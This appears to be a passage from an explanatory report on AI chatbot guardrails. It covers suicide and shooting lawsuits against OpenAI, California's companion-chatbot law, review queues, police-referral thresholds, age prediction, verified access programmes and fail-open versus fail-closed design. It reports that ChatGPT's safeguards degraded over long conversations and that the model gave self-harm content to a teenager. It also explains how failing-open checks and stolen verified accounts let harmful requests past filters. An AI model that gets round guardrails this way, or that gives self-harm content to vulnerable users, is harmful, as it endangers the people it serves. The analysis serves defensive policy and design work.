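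OpenAI acknowledged a related weakness on the day the Raines sued. In a post quoted in the complaint, the company wrote that its safeguards were more reliable in short exchanges and that parts of the model's safety training "may degrade" in long ones. The Raines' lawyers also point to test results that OpenAI published with GPT-5. On self-harm instructions, GPT-4o, the model in the case, had a success rate of 100% on single prompts but 73.5% in conversations with several turns. Testing only single prompts would not have revealed the problem.

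In the August post, OpenAI also admitted that its classifier sometimes underestimated the severity of content and said it would refine its safeguards, according to Briefly's *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is "helping people"*. The company planned to build a network of licensed professionals whom people could contact through ChatGPT. By then it had started to test new models in longer conversations, as the GPT-5 results show, which addresses the weakness more directly than another helpline message would.

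Many other lawsuits followed the Raines' suit. A California court has coordinated mental health cases about ChatGPT into a single proceeding, according to an OpenAI update. The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) counted 33 coordinated lawsuits on 1 December 2026.

### What California requires of companion chatbots

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), which the governor signed that October, now requires companion chatbots to respond when a user expresses suicidal thoughts. It defines these as AI systems that give humanlike responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several conversations. It exempts some video game characters, some voice assistants, and bots used only for customer service. The exemptions don't list general assistants such as ChatGPT, which could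 meet the definition.

The operator of a companion chatbot may not let it talk to users without a protocol for preventing it from producing content about suicide or self-harm. If a user expresses suicidal thoughts, the operator must show a notice that refers them to a crisis service, such as a suicide hotline. The operator must also publish details of the protocol on its website. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

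The notice the law requires is a default between a silent flag and a block. The operator does not have to end the conversation, have a person read it, or tell the police or the user's family. An unnecessary notice takes a few seconds of a harmless user's time, so the operator can use a much lower threshold for showing one than for blocking. Because operators could owe $1,000 in damages for a missed user but face no penalty for an unnecessary notice, they may show too many, and users may learn to ignore them.

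If ChatGPT did direct Adam Raine to help more than 100 times, a notice might have made little difference to him. The failure his parents describe has more to do with the duty to prevent harmful content.

From 1 July 2027, operators must report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how many crisis notices they issued and how they detect and respond to suicidal thoughts. The reports may not contain personal information. The number of notices will be hard to interpret because a rise could mean more users in crisis, a more sensitive classifier or more false alarms. Operators don't have to report how many notices were unnecessary or how many users they missed. The state would learn more about both errors if clinicians checked a small sample of conversations, though they would have to read very private messages.

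California went further in September 2026 and enacted a set of laws to protect children online, including limits on chatbot sessions (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*).

### The account linked to the Tumbler Ridge shooting

Human review does not guarantee that a flag leads to the right action. On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people, six of them children, and then herself in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had flagged and banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier but had not told the police.

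OpenAI's vice president of global policy described the process in a letter to Canada's AI minister (O'Leary, 2026). In June 2025, an automated system detected the account and sent it to human reviewers, who had to decide whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to refer the account to the police. OpenAI closed the account for breaking the rules but didn't refer it to the police because it found no "credible and imminent planning" of violence, its threshold for referral at the time.

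Accounts differ on how the company reached that decision. OpenAI confirmed that staff had considered a referral and decided the conversations did not warrant one, according to CP24 (2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that about a dozen employees had reviewed the account and some wanted to call the police, but the company's leaders decided against it, according to *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice* by Edelson PC, the law firm that represents the Raines. British Columbia later alleged in a lawsuit that chief executive Sam Altman and other leaders had overruled safety staff who recommended contacting the police. The province relies on whistleblowers who spoke to the Journal, according to Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026), which cites the Guardian. The lawsuit therefore does not independently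 confirm the Journal's report.

After the ban, Van Rootselaar opened a second ChatGPT account, which OpenAI's system for detecting returning offenders missed. The company found it only after her name became public. If reviewers had known that both accounts were hers, they could have judged the new conversations in light of the old ones. A ban without reliable detection of new accounts can therefore leave a company knowing less about someone it considers dangerous.

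OpenAI has since loosened its criteria for referrals. O'Leary wrote that the company now takes into account that someone planning violence may not tell ChatGPT the target, the means and the timing. Mental health and behavioural experts help assess difficult cases. Under the new criteria, OpenAI would have referred the account it banned in June 2025. The company also promised a direct contact point for the Canadian police, better detection of repeat offenders and regular reviews of the thresholds its automated systems use to detect violence.

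Some of this change may have come before the shooting, since O'Leary dated the work with outside experts to "several months ago". But the letter does not mention reopening old cases under the new criteria. A company that loosens its threshold for referrals should consider reopening at least the cases behind its most serious recent bans, because otherwise the new rule protects people only from users the system flags in the future.

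### What the courts have to decide

British Columbia sued OpenAI in California on 21 September 2026, claiming that one phone call to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police could have prevented the Tumbler Ridge attack (Owen, *B.C. sues OpenAI*, 2026). Survivors and victims' relatives are also suing. Altman wrote to the community in the spring that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted the police (The Canadian Press, *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations*, 2026), but his apology does not settle whether OpenAI had a legal duty to do so.

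On 7 December, OpenAI asked the courts to dismiss the cases. It argued that it does not share a psychotherapist's duty to warn when a patient seriously threatens an identifiable person. It also said that ChatGPT had refused Van Rootselaar's prompts more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026), which cites TechCrunch.

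OpenAI uses the 1,800 refusals to defend the model's behaviour, but so many refusals to one person could also have served as a warning. A product can count refusals per account without anyone reading the conversations, then refer accounts with unusually high counts to a reviewer. How useful this would have been depends on what ChatGPT refused and how many of the refusals came after the ban, when she was using the second account.

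Outsiders have had trouble judging the reviewers' decision without seeing the conversations. In September, British Columbia's attorney general said OpenAI had refused to share them with the province (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). On 3 December, a US federal judge rejected OpenAI's request to keep the conversations sealed and ordered their release on 8 December, except those about weapons and explosives. Many of the conversations had already appeared in the press.

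Even with the logs, it may be impossible to know what a call to the police in June 2025 would have achieved. By OpenAI's account, they would have received a report about someone with no evident imminent plan, but they might have been able to combine it with information OpenAI didn't have, such as earlier contact with the family or access to guns. This is a reason for the company to refer cases at a lower threshold than it would if it had to judge the danger from the conversation alone.

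### How many alarms people can review

Reviewers can consider context that a classifier misses, but they are slow. If a chatbot has 1,000,000 conversations a day and its guardrail flags 0.5% of them, that is 5,000 flagged conversations a day. If each reviewer reads cases for six hours per shift, the number of reviewers needed depends on how long each case takes.

| Minutes per case | Cases per reviewer per day | Reviewers needed each day |
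|---|---|---|
| 2 | 180 | 28 |
| 6 | 60 | 84 |
| 20 | 18 | 278 |

A reviewer may need only two minutes to recognise an obvious false alarm, such as a question about a crime novel, but reading months of conversation to decide whether to call the police would take far longer than 20 minutes.

If the company has only 50 reviewers and each case takes six minutes, they can handle 3,000 cases a day. The backlog grows by 2,000 a day and reaches 60,000 after 30 days. If reviewers take the oldest cases first, someone flagged on the thirtieth day will wait 20 days. Human review then offers little protection to a person in immediate danger, unless the product takes automatic action in the meantime.

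Delays can be long even when there are enough reviewers on average. Suppose one reviewer can handle s cases an hour, and cases arrive at random at an average rate of a per hour. If review times vary a lot as well, a standard formula for queues gives the average wait in hours:

wait = a / (s × (s − a))

A reviewer who spends six minutes on each case can handle 10 an hour. If eight cases arrive an hour, the average wait is 24 minutes. If 9.5 arrive, it is 1.9 hours. A large team with a shared queue has shorter waits, but they also rise steeply as the team nears full capacity. A company that wants urgent cases read within minutes therefore has to pay for reviewers who are sometimes idle.

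If 100 of the 5,000 daily alarms concern someone in real danger, a reviewer who reads 60 alarms a day will see about one such person. With so few real cases, reviewers may stop paying attention, as Axelsson predicted for security staff.

Reading the highest-scoring messages first would save time, but reviewers could miss a slow escalation. Based on the figures in the Raine complaint, reviewers who read only messages with scores above 90% would have seen 23 of the 377 flagged messages and missed the last photograph. If they had instead ranked accounts by the number of recent flags, an account with more than 20 a week would probably have been near the top. Grouping flags by account also shortens the queue, because a reviewer can assess 20 messages from the same person as one case.

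### When to tell the police

After reviewing a case, the company needs a threshold for reporting it. OpenAI's old policy required "an imminent and credible risk" of serious physical harm to others, according to Edelson PC. That standard excludes most people who write about violence in fiction or in anger, but also someone who intends to attack and never mentions a date. OpenAI's new criteria are meant to address the latter problem.

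The downside of loosening such a rule depends on how many harmless people the looser rule would expose. Suppose that 5 of the 5,000 daily alarms come from people who will attack someone unless the police intervene. (The real share is probably much lower.) Under a strict rule, reviewers report two of the five and 0.1% of everyone else, while under a flexible rule they report four of the five and 1% of everyone else.

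| Rule | Real threats reported | Real threats missed | Harmless people reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Flexible | 4 | 1 | 50 |

Each day, the flexible rule finds two more real threats but gets 45 more harmless people reported. If the police could prevent every attack they heard about, the flexible rule would be better if missing a real threat was more than about 22 times as bad as reporting a harmless person. If they could prevent only one in ten, missing a threat would have to be about 225 times as bad. A shooting that kills eight people could easily meet either standard. But the flexible rule would also get about 18,000 harmless people a year reported, which few police forces could investigate properly.

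A wrongful report can bring police to the home of someone who is mentally ill and frightened, and may leave that person with a police record because of a short story or an angry message. Review can also harm users who are never reported. If they expect strangers to read their conversations, they may stop talking about violent or suicidal thoughts, which would deprive them of an outlet and make warnings harder to find. Shelby Rowe, a suicide prevention expert, raised the privacy problem with human moderation in eWeek's *Lawsuit Alleges OpenAI Relaxed ChatGPT Guardrails Before Teen’s Death*. She also said that AI lacks the nuanced understanding needed to recognise distress and respond properly, so removing the human reviewers would not solve the problem.

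In August 2025, OpenAI said it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy, Briefly reports. There is a good case for treating threats to others differently, because the potential victims have not agreed to the risk and cannot protect themselves if nobody warns them. A person with suicidal thoughts may be better served by a crisis counsellor than by a police officer. It is still unclear what a company should do when someone is in immediate danger and ignores every helpline message. Adam Raine appears to have done this, judging by OpenAI's own figure of more than 100 such messages.

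A company can test a new referral rule much as it would test a new filter. Reviewers apply the old and new rules to the same past cases, without contacting anyone, and outside experts examine the cases where the results differ. This would show how many more harmless people the new rule would expose, and whether it catches cases the old one missed. If a past case still looks dangerous, though, the company should report it.

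## Different defaults for different users

A product can keep its filter strict for unknown users and loosen it for those who have shown who they are. ChatGPT does this with age, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft do it for customers who need a looser filter for their work.

The argument for this design comes from the base rate. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 requests for help breaking into a computer system is malicious when the user is unknown, but only 1 in 100,000 when the user is vetted security staff. Suppose also that a flag from the guardrail multiplies the odds that a request is malicious by 100. A flagged request then has about a 9% chance of being malicious if the user is unknown and about a 0.1% chance if the user is vetted. A product that blocks requests with more than a 1% chance of being malicious should stop the unknown user and let the vetted one through, even if they typed the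 same words.

### How ChatGPT estimates age

OpenAI began rolling out age prediction on ChatGPT's consumer plans in January 2026. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), a model estimates whether someone is under 18 from the account's age, the times of day the person is active, usage patterns over time and the person's stated age. OpenAI's help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, also lists the general topics people talk about. The prediction can override a stated date of birth. It can also change later, so an adult may lose the adult version after months of using it.

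Since August, OpenAI has directed users its system judges to be minors to ChatGPT for Teens, according to *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026). This version reduces graphic violence, risky viral challenges, sexual or violent role play, and content that promotes extreme dieting. Users keep their accounts and can still use ChatGPT to study and write.

OpenAI says it will default to the under-18 experience if it is not confident about someone's age or has incomplete information. This resembles failing closed, except that the product restricts the user instead of stopping the request.

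Whether that is the right default depends on how many users are minors. The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode* cites a Wall Street Journal report that ChatGPT had about 100 million under-age users a week. OpenAI claimed over a billion weekly ChatGPT users by September 2026, according to *ChatGPT for Teens*, a risk assessment by Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that rates technology for families. An account OpenAI knows nothing about therefore has roughly a 10% chance of belonging to a minor. By the threshold rule, the teen version is the better default if leaving a minor in the adult version is more than nine times as bad as restricting an adult. An easy appeal strengthens the case for the teen version because wrongly restricting an adult then does less harm.

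### Adults in teen mode and teenagers in adult mode

OpenAI gives no error rate in its January announcement or on its help page. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports that "more than a few" adult subscribers had ended up in the teen version, which is too vague to show how common the mistake is. The Decoder relays a report that the system at times classed about 12% of minors as adults. That would be 12 million people a week, although the figure dates from early 2026 and the system may have improved since.

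The table assumes a billion users, 100 million of them minors, and a system that misses 12% of the minors. The share of adults the system wrongly restricts is invented.

| Adults wrongly restricted | Adults in the teen version | Share of teen-version users who are minors |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 million | 91% |
| 5% | 45 million | 66% |
| 10% | 90 million | 49% |

Minors are far more common than people seeking weapons, so most of the users the system flags as minors could be minors even if it also restricted 5% of adults. But it would still be asking 45 million adults for a selfie to verify their age.

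Common Sense Media tested whether ChatGPT detects minors who register as adults. Its testers registered several accounts as 19-year-olds and posed as young adolescents, sending about 1,000 prompts over seven days. They discussed puberty, locker combinations and middle-school homework. ChatGPT never switched the accounts to the teen version, even after the testers said they were 13 and its replies acknowledged this.

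It seems OpenAI's rule for doubtful cases should have caught these accounts. The system may rely heavily on the registered age, or it may need more than a week of behaviour to change its estimate. Either way, a teenager who lies at sign-up can spend at least a week in the adult version.

The problem is probably that chatbots don't act when they recognise a child. *Actions Speak Louder Than Chats* (2026) reports 1,050 experiments on five popular chatbots, including ChatGPT, in December 2025 and January 2026. When a prompt stated the user's age or school grade, the chatbots estimated the age with 93% to 99% accuracy. With indirect clues, such as a favourite television show, accuracy rose from 19% to 42% as the clues accumulated. None of the chatbots blocked users it had identified as under 13, although all five companies' policies barred such children, except on Google's supervised accounts.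 The experiments mostly predate OpenAI's rollout, so they don't test its age prediction. But together with the later test, they suggest that OpenAI could catch some teenagers just by acting on what they say. A parent or teacher typing on a child's behalf would sometimes trigger such a rule by mistake.

A teenager whom the system fails to identify can get violent or sexual role play that the teen version would refuse, and may see advertising. An adult whom it wrongly restricts loses access to legitimate material. OpenAI's January list of restricted content included depictions of self-harm, so the restrictions could affect an adult writing a memoir about their own recovery.

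Placing a user in the correct age group doesn't guarantee good protection either. Common Sense Media ran 201 prompts that called for a crisis resource on accounts registered to 13-year-olds, before and after the teen version launched. The share of answers that named a crisis hotline fell from 33% to 23%, while the share that encouraged the user to involve a trusted adult rose from 87% to 94%. OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between the two rounds, so the new settings may not have caused these changes.

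### The privacy cost of proving one's age

An adult in the teen version can appeal through Persona, an identity-checking company. Depending on the country, Persona asks for a live selfie, a government ID or both. Persona deletes the images within seven days of verification, according to OpenAI, which never receives them. The help page says OpenAI receives a date of birth or an age prediction, which is more than it needs to choose between two versions, although TechRadar describes the result as a yes or no.

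Some users object to being asked for verification. One Reddit user quoted by TechRadar would rather cancel the subscription than send a selfie. An adult who refuses verification stays restricted after a false alarm, however quick the appeal is for others. According to the help page, verification is also unavailable on some accounts, although adults moved out of the adult version by a new prediction can verify at any time.

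Age prediction reduces everyone else's privacy too, because it analyses when people use ChatGPT and what they talk about. Verifying one's age turns it off, so adults have to accept either the analysis or the identity check.

Fowler (2026), in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe*, called for faster detection or stronger age checks before anyone gets access. Checks at sign-up would stop more teenagers from posing as adults, but they would require hundreds of millions of adults to prove their age, not only those the system flags as possible minors. *Actions Speak Louder Than Chats* describes a less intrusive technique in which people verify their age once on their own device, which then shares with each service only whether they are above a certain age, such as 18.

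### Verified access for security and biology

Age prediction sorts people automatically, while professional access usually starts with an application. The table draws on Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) and *Claude Mythos 5.2*, and on the companies' other programme pages. The OpenAI cybersecurity terms in the table are for GPT-5.5, an earlier model.

| Programme | Who can qualify | What the company loosens | What remains |
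|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, cybersecurity | Security professionals and teams | Fewer blocks, in three tiers of access | 30-day data retention by default on Mythos models |
| Anthropic, life sciences | Life science professionals | Safeguards on biology work | A more permissive set of safeguards, plus the same retention on Mythos models |
| OpenAI, cybersecurity | Individuals and organisations doing authorised security work | Refusals of approved defensive tasks, and of some offensive testing at the highest level | Other safeguards, usage policies and account controls |
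| OpenAI, life sciences | Applicants with an OpenAI account representative | Limits on detail in dual-use answers | Blocks on weapons-related answers, and monitoring for abuse |
| Microsoft, modified filters | Customers that Microsoft approves | The content filter, which they can turn off or set to label only | Abuse monitoring, a separate system from the filter |

Anthropic's programmes grew out of a much smaller one. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June, it also gave a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers access to Claude Mythos 5, the same model with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted. Anthropic chose the group through Project Glasswing, its scheme for protecting critical software, and worked with the US government. Since October, security teams have been able to apply for one of three tiers. Anthropic says its publicly available models still "block most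 cyber work".

Anthropic became more cautious about how far to relax its biology safeguards. In June, it planned to give a small number of researchers Fable 5 with the biology and chemistry safeguards removed and the cybersecurity safeguards kept. Anthropic says it had enrolled the first participants by late August. Its Life Sciences Verification Program now loosens safeguards instead of removing them, so a verified biologist may still run into a filter.

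In biology, a company can also learn things from a user's identity that it cannot learn from the request. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a blood pressure drug that scientists developed by isolating components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. A poisoner and a drug developer might ask very similar questions about such a toxin, so even a more accurate text classifier would have little basis for distinguishing them. Evidence that the user works in a drug laboratory would help.

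OpenAI's cybersecurity programme ties the level of access to the type of work. Standard GPT-5.5 can review code for weaknesses, and verified defenders get fewer refusals when they analyse malware or confirm that a flaw is real. They may need separate approval to use GPT-5.5-Cyber for penetration testing or writing exploits. IT Brief New Zealand reports that the first version of this model was more permissive but not much more capable. Access to a more permissive model mainly reduces false alarms, whereas access to a more capable one also increases the damage a dishonest user could do.

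How much customers benefit from verification depends heavily on what they do. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific work with software tools, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%. Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks where Fable's safeguards intervene. A researcher whose work looks like the average task on that test would gain almost nothing from verification, but a virologist could gain a lot, since Fable still sends most biology research to a weaker model.

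### Who gets left out

Verification helps only people who can get verified. Andy Bell's startup, Trellis, handles sensitive data and had already set Microsoft's filter to block only content rated high in severity. Bell (2026) reported in *Azure OpenAI API* that the filter still blocked a prompt in which Trellis could find nothing high-risk, even after the company removed every passage that someone might misread.

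Bell applied for permission to modify the filter, and Microsoft refused, giving the reason as "Unmanaged". A managed customer is generally one that works with a Microsoft account team. If that was the only reason, Microsoft turned Trellis down because of their commercial relationship, regardless of the product's risk. Trellis had spent a year building the product and could do nothing to qualify, since Microsoft said it was not accepting applications for managed status.

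Such a rule may be practical for Microsoft because an account team already knows something about its customers and can follow up if something goes wrong, while checking an unknown startup takes time. But a company's size is weak evidence of how it will use the model. Bell also describes only one case, and nobody outside the company can tell whether the blocked prompt was harmless.

Other programmes have similar barriers. OpenAI's life science applicants have to go through an account representative, which a small laboratory may not have. Individuals can apply to its cybersecurity programme, but OpenAI assesses applicants partly on their ability to strengthen the wider cybersecurity ecosystem. A large security company can demonstrate this more easily than a student who looks for flaws in free software. Anthropic makes Mythos 5.2 available to vetted organisations, so an independent researcher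 may be unable to get access.

Customers approved for OpenAI's cybersecurity access may use it only for internal work, not in products for others. A small firm that sells a security tool to local hospitals can use the looser model to protect its own network, but must run the tool on the standard model. The rule is understandable, since OpenAI can't vet the tool's users, but it favours hospitals big enough to employ their own security staff.

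These barriers matter more if verified access reduces the pressure to improve the public filter. Once the largest customers are exempt, the users who still get false alarms are those with the least influence over the company. Anthropic says it is still working to reduce false positives in secure coding for everyone, and its fallbacks have become less frequent since June. Small users benefit from that work without having to apply for anything.

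Shared resources could also lower the barriers. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026), from the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative, supports tiers of access based on risk. It recommends that funders offer cheap or free computing to developers who follow suitable access procedures, and pay for new access platforms where needed. The framework concerns specialised biology tools, but an independent body could vet small laboratories for several chatbot companies in a similar way. In a separate plan for scientists, Anthropic already lets verified laboratory heads add their researchers. A company that did the same for looser filters would have to hold each laboratory head responsible for everyone they added.

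### When a verified user is the threat

A credential shows who someone is, or at least whose account it is, but not what the person intends. In September 2026, Anthropic reported five cases in which scientists had used Claude for research that could have supported the development of biological weapons (Gounder, 2026, *Anthropic report*). Anthropic blocked the scientists, according to *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (CBS News). These cases are far from proof that anyone was building a weapon, but people with the training to misuse advanced biology would often pass a check of their qualifications.

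Criminals can also steal verified accounts, and a few stolen accounts would be enough to undo the statistical case for giving verified users a looser filter. In the example at the start of this section, 1 in 100,000 requests from vetted staff was malicious. If attackers took over one verified account in 1,000 and used it as heavily as its owner had, the share would rise to about 1 in 1,000, the same as among unknown users.

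Verified users face less blocking, so monitoring has to make up for some of the difference. In June, Anthropic began to require 30-day retention of all traffic on its Mythos-class models, including Fable, to look for attacks spread over many requests. It promised to use the data only for safety, not for training new models, and to log every time a person looked at it.

Retention is a problem for customers who cannot let a supplier store their prompts, such as a company investigating a confidential security breach. Anthropic is developing a system that would run automated checks on data stored in the customer's own infrastructure. Until that system is available, Anthropic lets eligible cybersecurity customers keep their existing zero-retention agreements when they use Mythos 5.2. If an intruder took over one of those accounts, Anthropic would have fewer records for finding out what the intruder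 had done.

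## What failing safe means in security engineering

Long before AI guardrails existed, security engineers had to decide what a system should do when one of its checks breaks. Their best-known answer, the principle of fail-safe defaults, is to refuse access unless there is a reason to grant it. This works well for files and accounts but less well for guardrails. After outages in 2025, Google and Cloudflare, which both check huge amounts of internet traffic, moved some of those checks towards failing open.

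### Why wrong refusals get noticed

Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder published the principle of fail-safe defaults in 1975 as one of eight for designing secure computer systems. The principle is to base access decisions "on permission rather than exclusion", wording that Massacci reprints in *Is 'deny access' a valid 'fail-safe default' principle for building security*. Saltzer and Schroeder credited the principle to E. Glaser, who had suggested it ten years earlier.

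Their argument is about what happens when someone makes a mistake. Suppose a company keeps payroll files on a shared server, and the administrator forgets to update the access list when staff change.

| | List of people to let in | List of people to keep out |
|---|---|---|
| Result of the mistake | A new accountant can't open the files | A dismissed accountant can still open the files |
| Who notices | The new accountant, the same morning | Possibly nobody |

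A system that grants access only by explicit permission tends to fail by refusing people, who will then complain. If it instead lists whom to exclude, it tends to fail by letting people in, and they have little reason to report the mistake. Saltzer and Schroeder also expected the designers of any large system to overlook parts of it, and requiring explicit permission keeps those parts closed.

Another of the eight principles, complete mediation, requires a system to check every access, including while it is starting up, recovering from a fault or shutting down. A guardrail that fails open breaks this rule whenever it is down.

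Saltzer and Schroeder also recognised that refusals can do harm. They counted it as a security violation when an intruder stops authorised people from using a system, for example by crashing it. They described their principles as warnings rather than absolute rules.

### How far the principle fits a guardrail

A guardrail blocks the content it detects as harmful and lets everything else through, so its misses may go unnoticed. A bank could avoid this with a chatbot that only gives answers from an approved list. Nobody could write such a list for a general assistant, because its users can ask about anything.

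A product can still apply the principle to the guardrail's verdict by passing only what the guardrail has classified as harmless, rather than blocking only what it has classified as harmful.

| What the guardrail returns | Product that blocks only on "harmful" | Product that passes only on "harmless" |
|---|---|---|
| "Harmless" | Passes | Passes |
| "Harmful" | Blocks | Blocks |
| Nothing | Passes | Blocks |

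A fail-open product and a fail-closed product behave identically until the guardrail breaks, so a developer who tests only with a working guardrail can't tell which one they have built. Saltzer and Schroeder's argument favours the fail-closed product because its users will complain within minutes of a breakdown. Failing closed doesn't prevent ordinary misses, where the guardrail wrongly returns "harmless" and both products pass the message.

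Noticing a guardrail failure quickly can greatly reduce the harm it causes. A product might receive 1,000,000 messages a day, 100 of them harmful, and have a guardrail that catches 95% of the harmful ones. If the guardrail fails open and nobody notices for two weeks, about 1,330 harmful messages that it would have caught get through. If an automatic alert reaches engineers at once and they fix the guardrail in half an hour, about two get through.

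Monitoring can therefore replace the complaints that Saltzer and Schroeder relied on. With a good alert, failing open lets about two harmful messages through in half an hour, while failing closed blocks about 20,800 harmless ones. Failing closed is then better only if letting a harmful message through is at least about 10,000 times as bad as blocking a harmless one. This assumes that attackers are no more active during the breakdown than at other times, which may be badly wrong.

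Failing open and keeping a log is also an old idea. Saltzer and Schroeder discussed systems that reliably record a breach instead of preventing it, but noted that a clever intruder could erase the record. A chatbot's logs should be safer, since a user who gets a harmful answer usually has no access to them. But a log is useful only if someone can still do something about the harm. For example, a company can change a leaked password it finds in its logs, but it can't take back weapon instructions that a user has already read.

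### Massacci's objection

Some locks should open when they fail. If the power goes out during a fire, an emergency exit should unlock so that people can leave, while a vault should stay locked.

Massacci argues that Saltzer and Schroeder's principle depends on the unstated assumption that people use computer systems to get information. If Alice asks for a file and the system refuses, she has the same information as before, so nothing bad has happened. But software now also controls physical things, and when it refuses to hand over control, they keep doing whatever they were doing, which may be dangerous.

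One of Massacci's examples is an attack on the internet connection of a heating system in Lappeenranta, Finland. The attack only stopped the heaters from contacting their home server, but they responded to the error by restarting, and kept restarting because they still had no connection, until the heating went off. Residents had a freezing week, and the only remedy was to disconnect the system by hand and reconnect it behind a firewall. Massacci asks what would have happened if the software had also refused manual access.

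The other example is the crash of an Ethiopian Airlines Boeing 737 Max on 10 March 2019. In Massacci's account, the pilots tried to take back control from the anti-stall software at 05:43:11. Nine seconds later, the software, acting on faulty sensor readings, overrode them and put the aircraft into a dive.

Both cases support the narrower point that a designer can't assume that denying a person control is safe, though neither is a clean example of an access check that failed closed. The heaters' designers had chosen a bad response to a lost connection, and the anti-stall software was acting on wrong data.

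Massacci doesn't recommend failing open instead. If a pilot on the ground could one day take over a troubled aircraft by satellite, passengers would want the system to accept that pilot and reject a terrorist. Designers have to work out which state is safe for each system.

A chatbot mostly provides information, so the old assumption that blocking a request leaves the user no worse off often holds. It holds for someone who asks for a recipe and gets an error. It is weaker for a patient who gets an error after asking about vaccines and autism, or for someone in crisis who gets one and then tells nobody else. It is weaker still for an agent that stops halfway through a task.

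### Kubernetes changed its default to failing closed

Kubernetes is software for running programs across a group of computers. Before it creates, changes or deletes anything, it can send the request to an "admission webhook", a separate service that checks it against an organisation's rules. Some webhooks only accept or reject requests, while others modify them, for example by adding a missing setting. Like a guardrail, a webhook handles a request before it takes effect, and it can crash or respond too late.

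If a Kubernetes webhook doesn't answer, its failure policy determines whether Kubernetes lets the request through ("Ignore") or rejects it ("Fail"). Kubernetes' *Deprecated API Migration Guide* records that the default changed from Ignore to Fail in version 1 of the webhook interface, available since Kubernetes 1.16, which was released in 2019. The default time limit also fell from 30 seconds to 10. A webhook that took 15 seconds would have answered in time under the old defaults, but Kubernetes now stops waiting after 10 seconds and rejects the request.

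The main argument for failing closed, given in a Kubernetes security checklist (2022), is that attackers can't get past the check by disabling it. The checklist also warns that failing closed can disrupt the cluster, and suggests a compromise in which critical checks fail closed and less critical ones fail open.

The UK's Ministry of Justice (2020) documented such a disruption. An update to the software that routes outside traffic to its services had added a webhook, which became a single point of failure. When a new copy of that software could not start because of a limit on the ministry's Amazon cloud resources, the call to the webhook failed and Kubernetes refused every request for a new route. The ministry took 3 hours and 17 minutes to resolve the problem, during which a team launching a new service could not have connected it to the outside world.

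A webhook that fails closed can also prevent its own repair. Open Policy Agent's *Failing Closed*, part of the documentation for the policy checker Gatekeeper, describes how this happens:

1. Someone deletes every computer in the cluster, including those that run Gatekeeper.
2. Kubernetes tries to add a new computer and asks Gatekeeper for approval.
3. Gatekeeper can't answer until it has a computer to run on.

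If a webhook that fails closed stops working and blocks requests, an administrator can recover by deleting its configuration, because Kubernetes does not send changes to that configuration through webhooks. This exemption is deliberate, and any check that fails closed needs a similar one. Deleting the configuration may not work if another program automatically restores it.

Even without a deadlock, failing closed makes the whole system depend on the check. If the cluster's control software works 99.95% of the time, the webhook works 99.9% and their failures are independent, both are working about 99.85% of the time. The time when the cluster can't be changed rises from about 22 minutes a month to about 65. By the same arithmetic, an AI product with five independent guardrails that fail closed and each work 99.9% of the time would be down for about 3.6 hours a month.

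Some add-on developers have kept the old default. Open Policy Agent sets Gatekeeper to Ignore in version 3.17 and relies on a later audit to find anything that got in unchecked. KEDA, another add-on, uses the same setting, according to its *Admission Webhooks*. An administrator who knows only that Kubernetes fails closed by default could therefore be wrong about their own cluster. Audits suit clusters fairly well because an administrator can remove a badly configured program later.

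Kubernetes' *Admission Webhook Good Practices* now recommends choosing a webhook's failure policy according to what the webhook does. Webhooks that modify requests should fail open, with a later check to confirm that the final result complies with the rules. If a webhook that adds a missing security setting is down, requests that already have the setting go through, and the later check rejects those that don't. The guide also advises administrators to start a new webhook of this kind in a test area on Ignore, the fail-open setting, so that configuration mistakes don't stop anyone's work.

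### Browsers and revoked certificates

Web browsers show the danger of failing open when an attacker can cause the failure. A secure website identifies itself with a certificate signed by a certificate authority. Anyone who steals the website's secret key can impersonate the site until the certificate expires. The authority can revoke the certificate early, but this only works if browsers find out about it.

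For years, many browsers checked with the certificate authority's server to see whether a certificate was still valid, but usually accepted the certificate if the server didn't respond. This policy, called "soft fail", had good reasons behind it. The servers were sometimes slow or down, and requiring a response would have cut users off from honest websites. It would also have caused problems on hotel Wi-Fi, where a guest who hasn't logged in often can't reach the authority's server, and the login page may itself use a certificate.

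However, an attacker with a stolen certificate usually has to intercept the victim's connection to use it, for instance by controlling the Wi-Fi network. The attacker can then also block the browser's query to the authority. When the browser gets no answer, it accepts the certificate anyway and connects to the impostor. In 2012, Adam Langley, who worked on Google's Chrome browser, compared soft-fail checks to a seat belt that snaps in a crash.

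A hypothetical example shows why browser makers found this hard to fix. Suppose one in a million connections uses a stolen certificate, and the attacker always blocks the check. Suppose the check also fails by accident on 0.1% of honest connections. Out of a million connections, about 1,001 get no answer, and only one of those is an attack.

| Policy when there is no answer | Attacks that succeed | Honest connections refused |
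|---|---|---|
| Fail open | 1 | 0 |
| Fail closed | 0 | about 1,000 |

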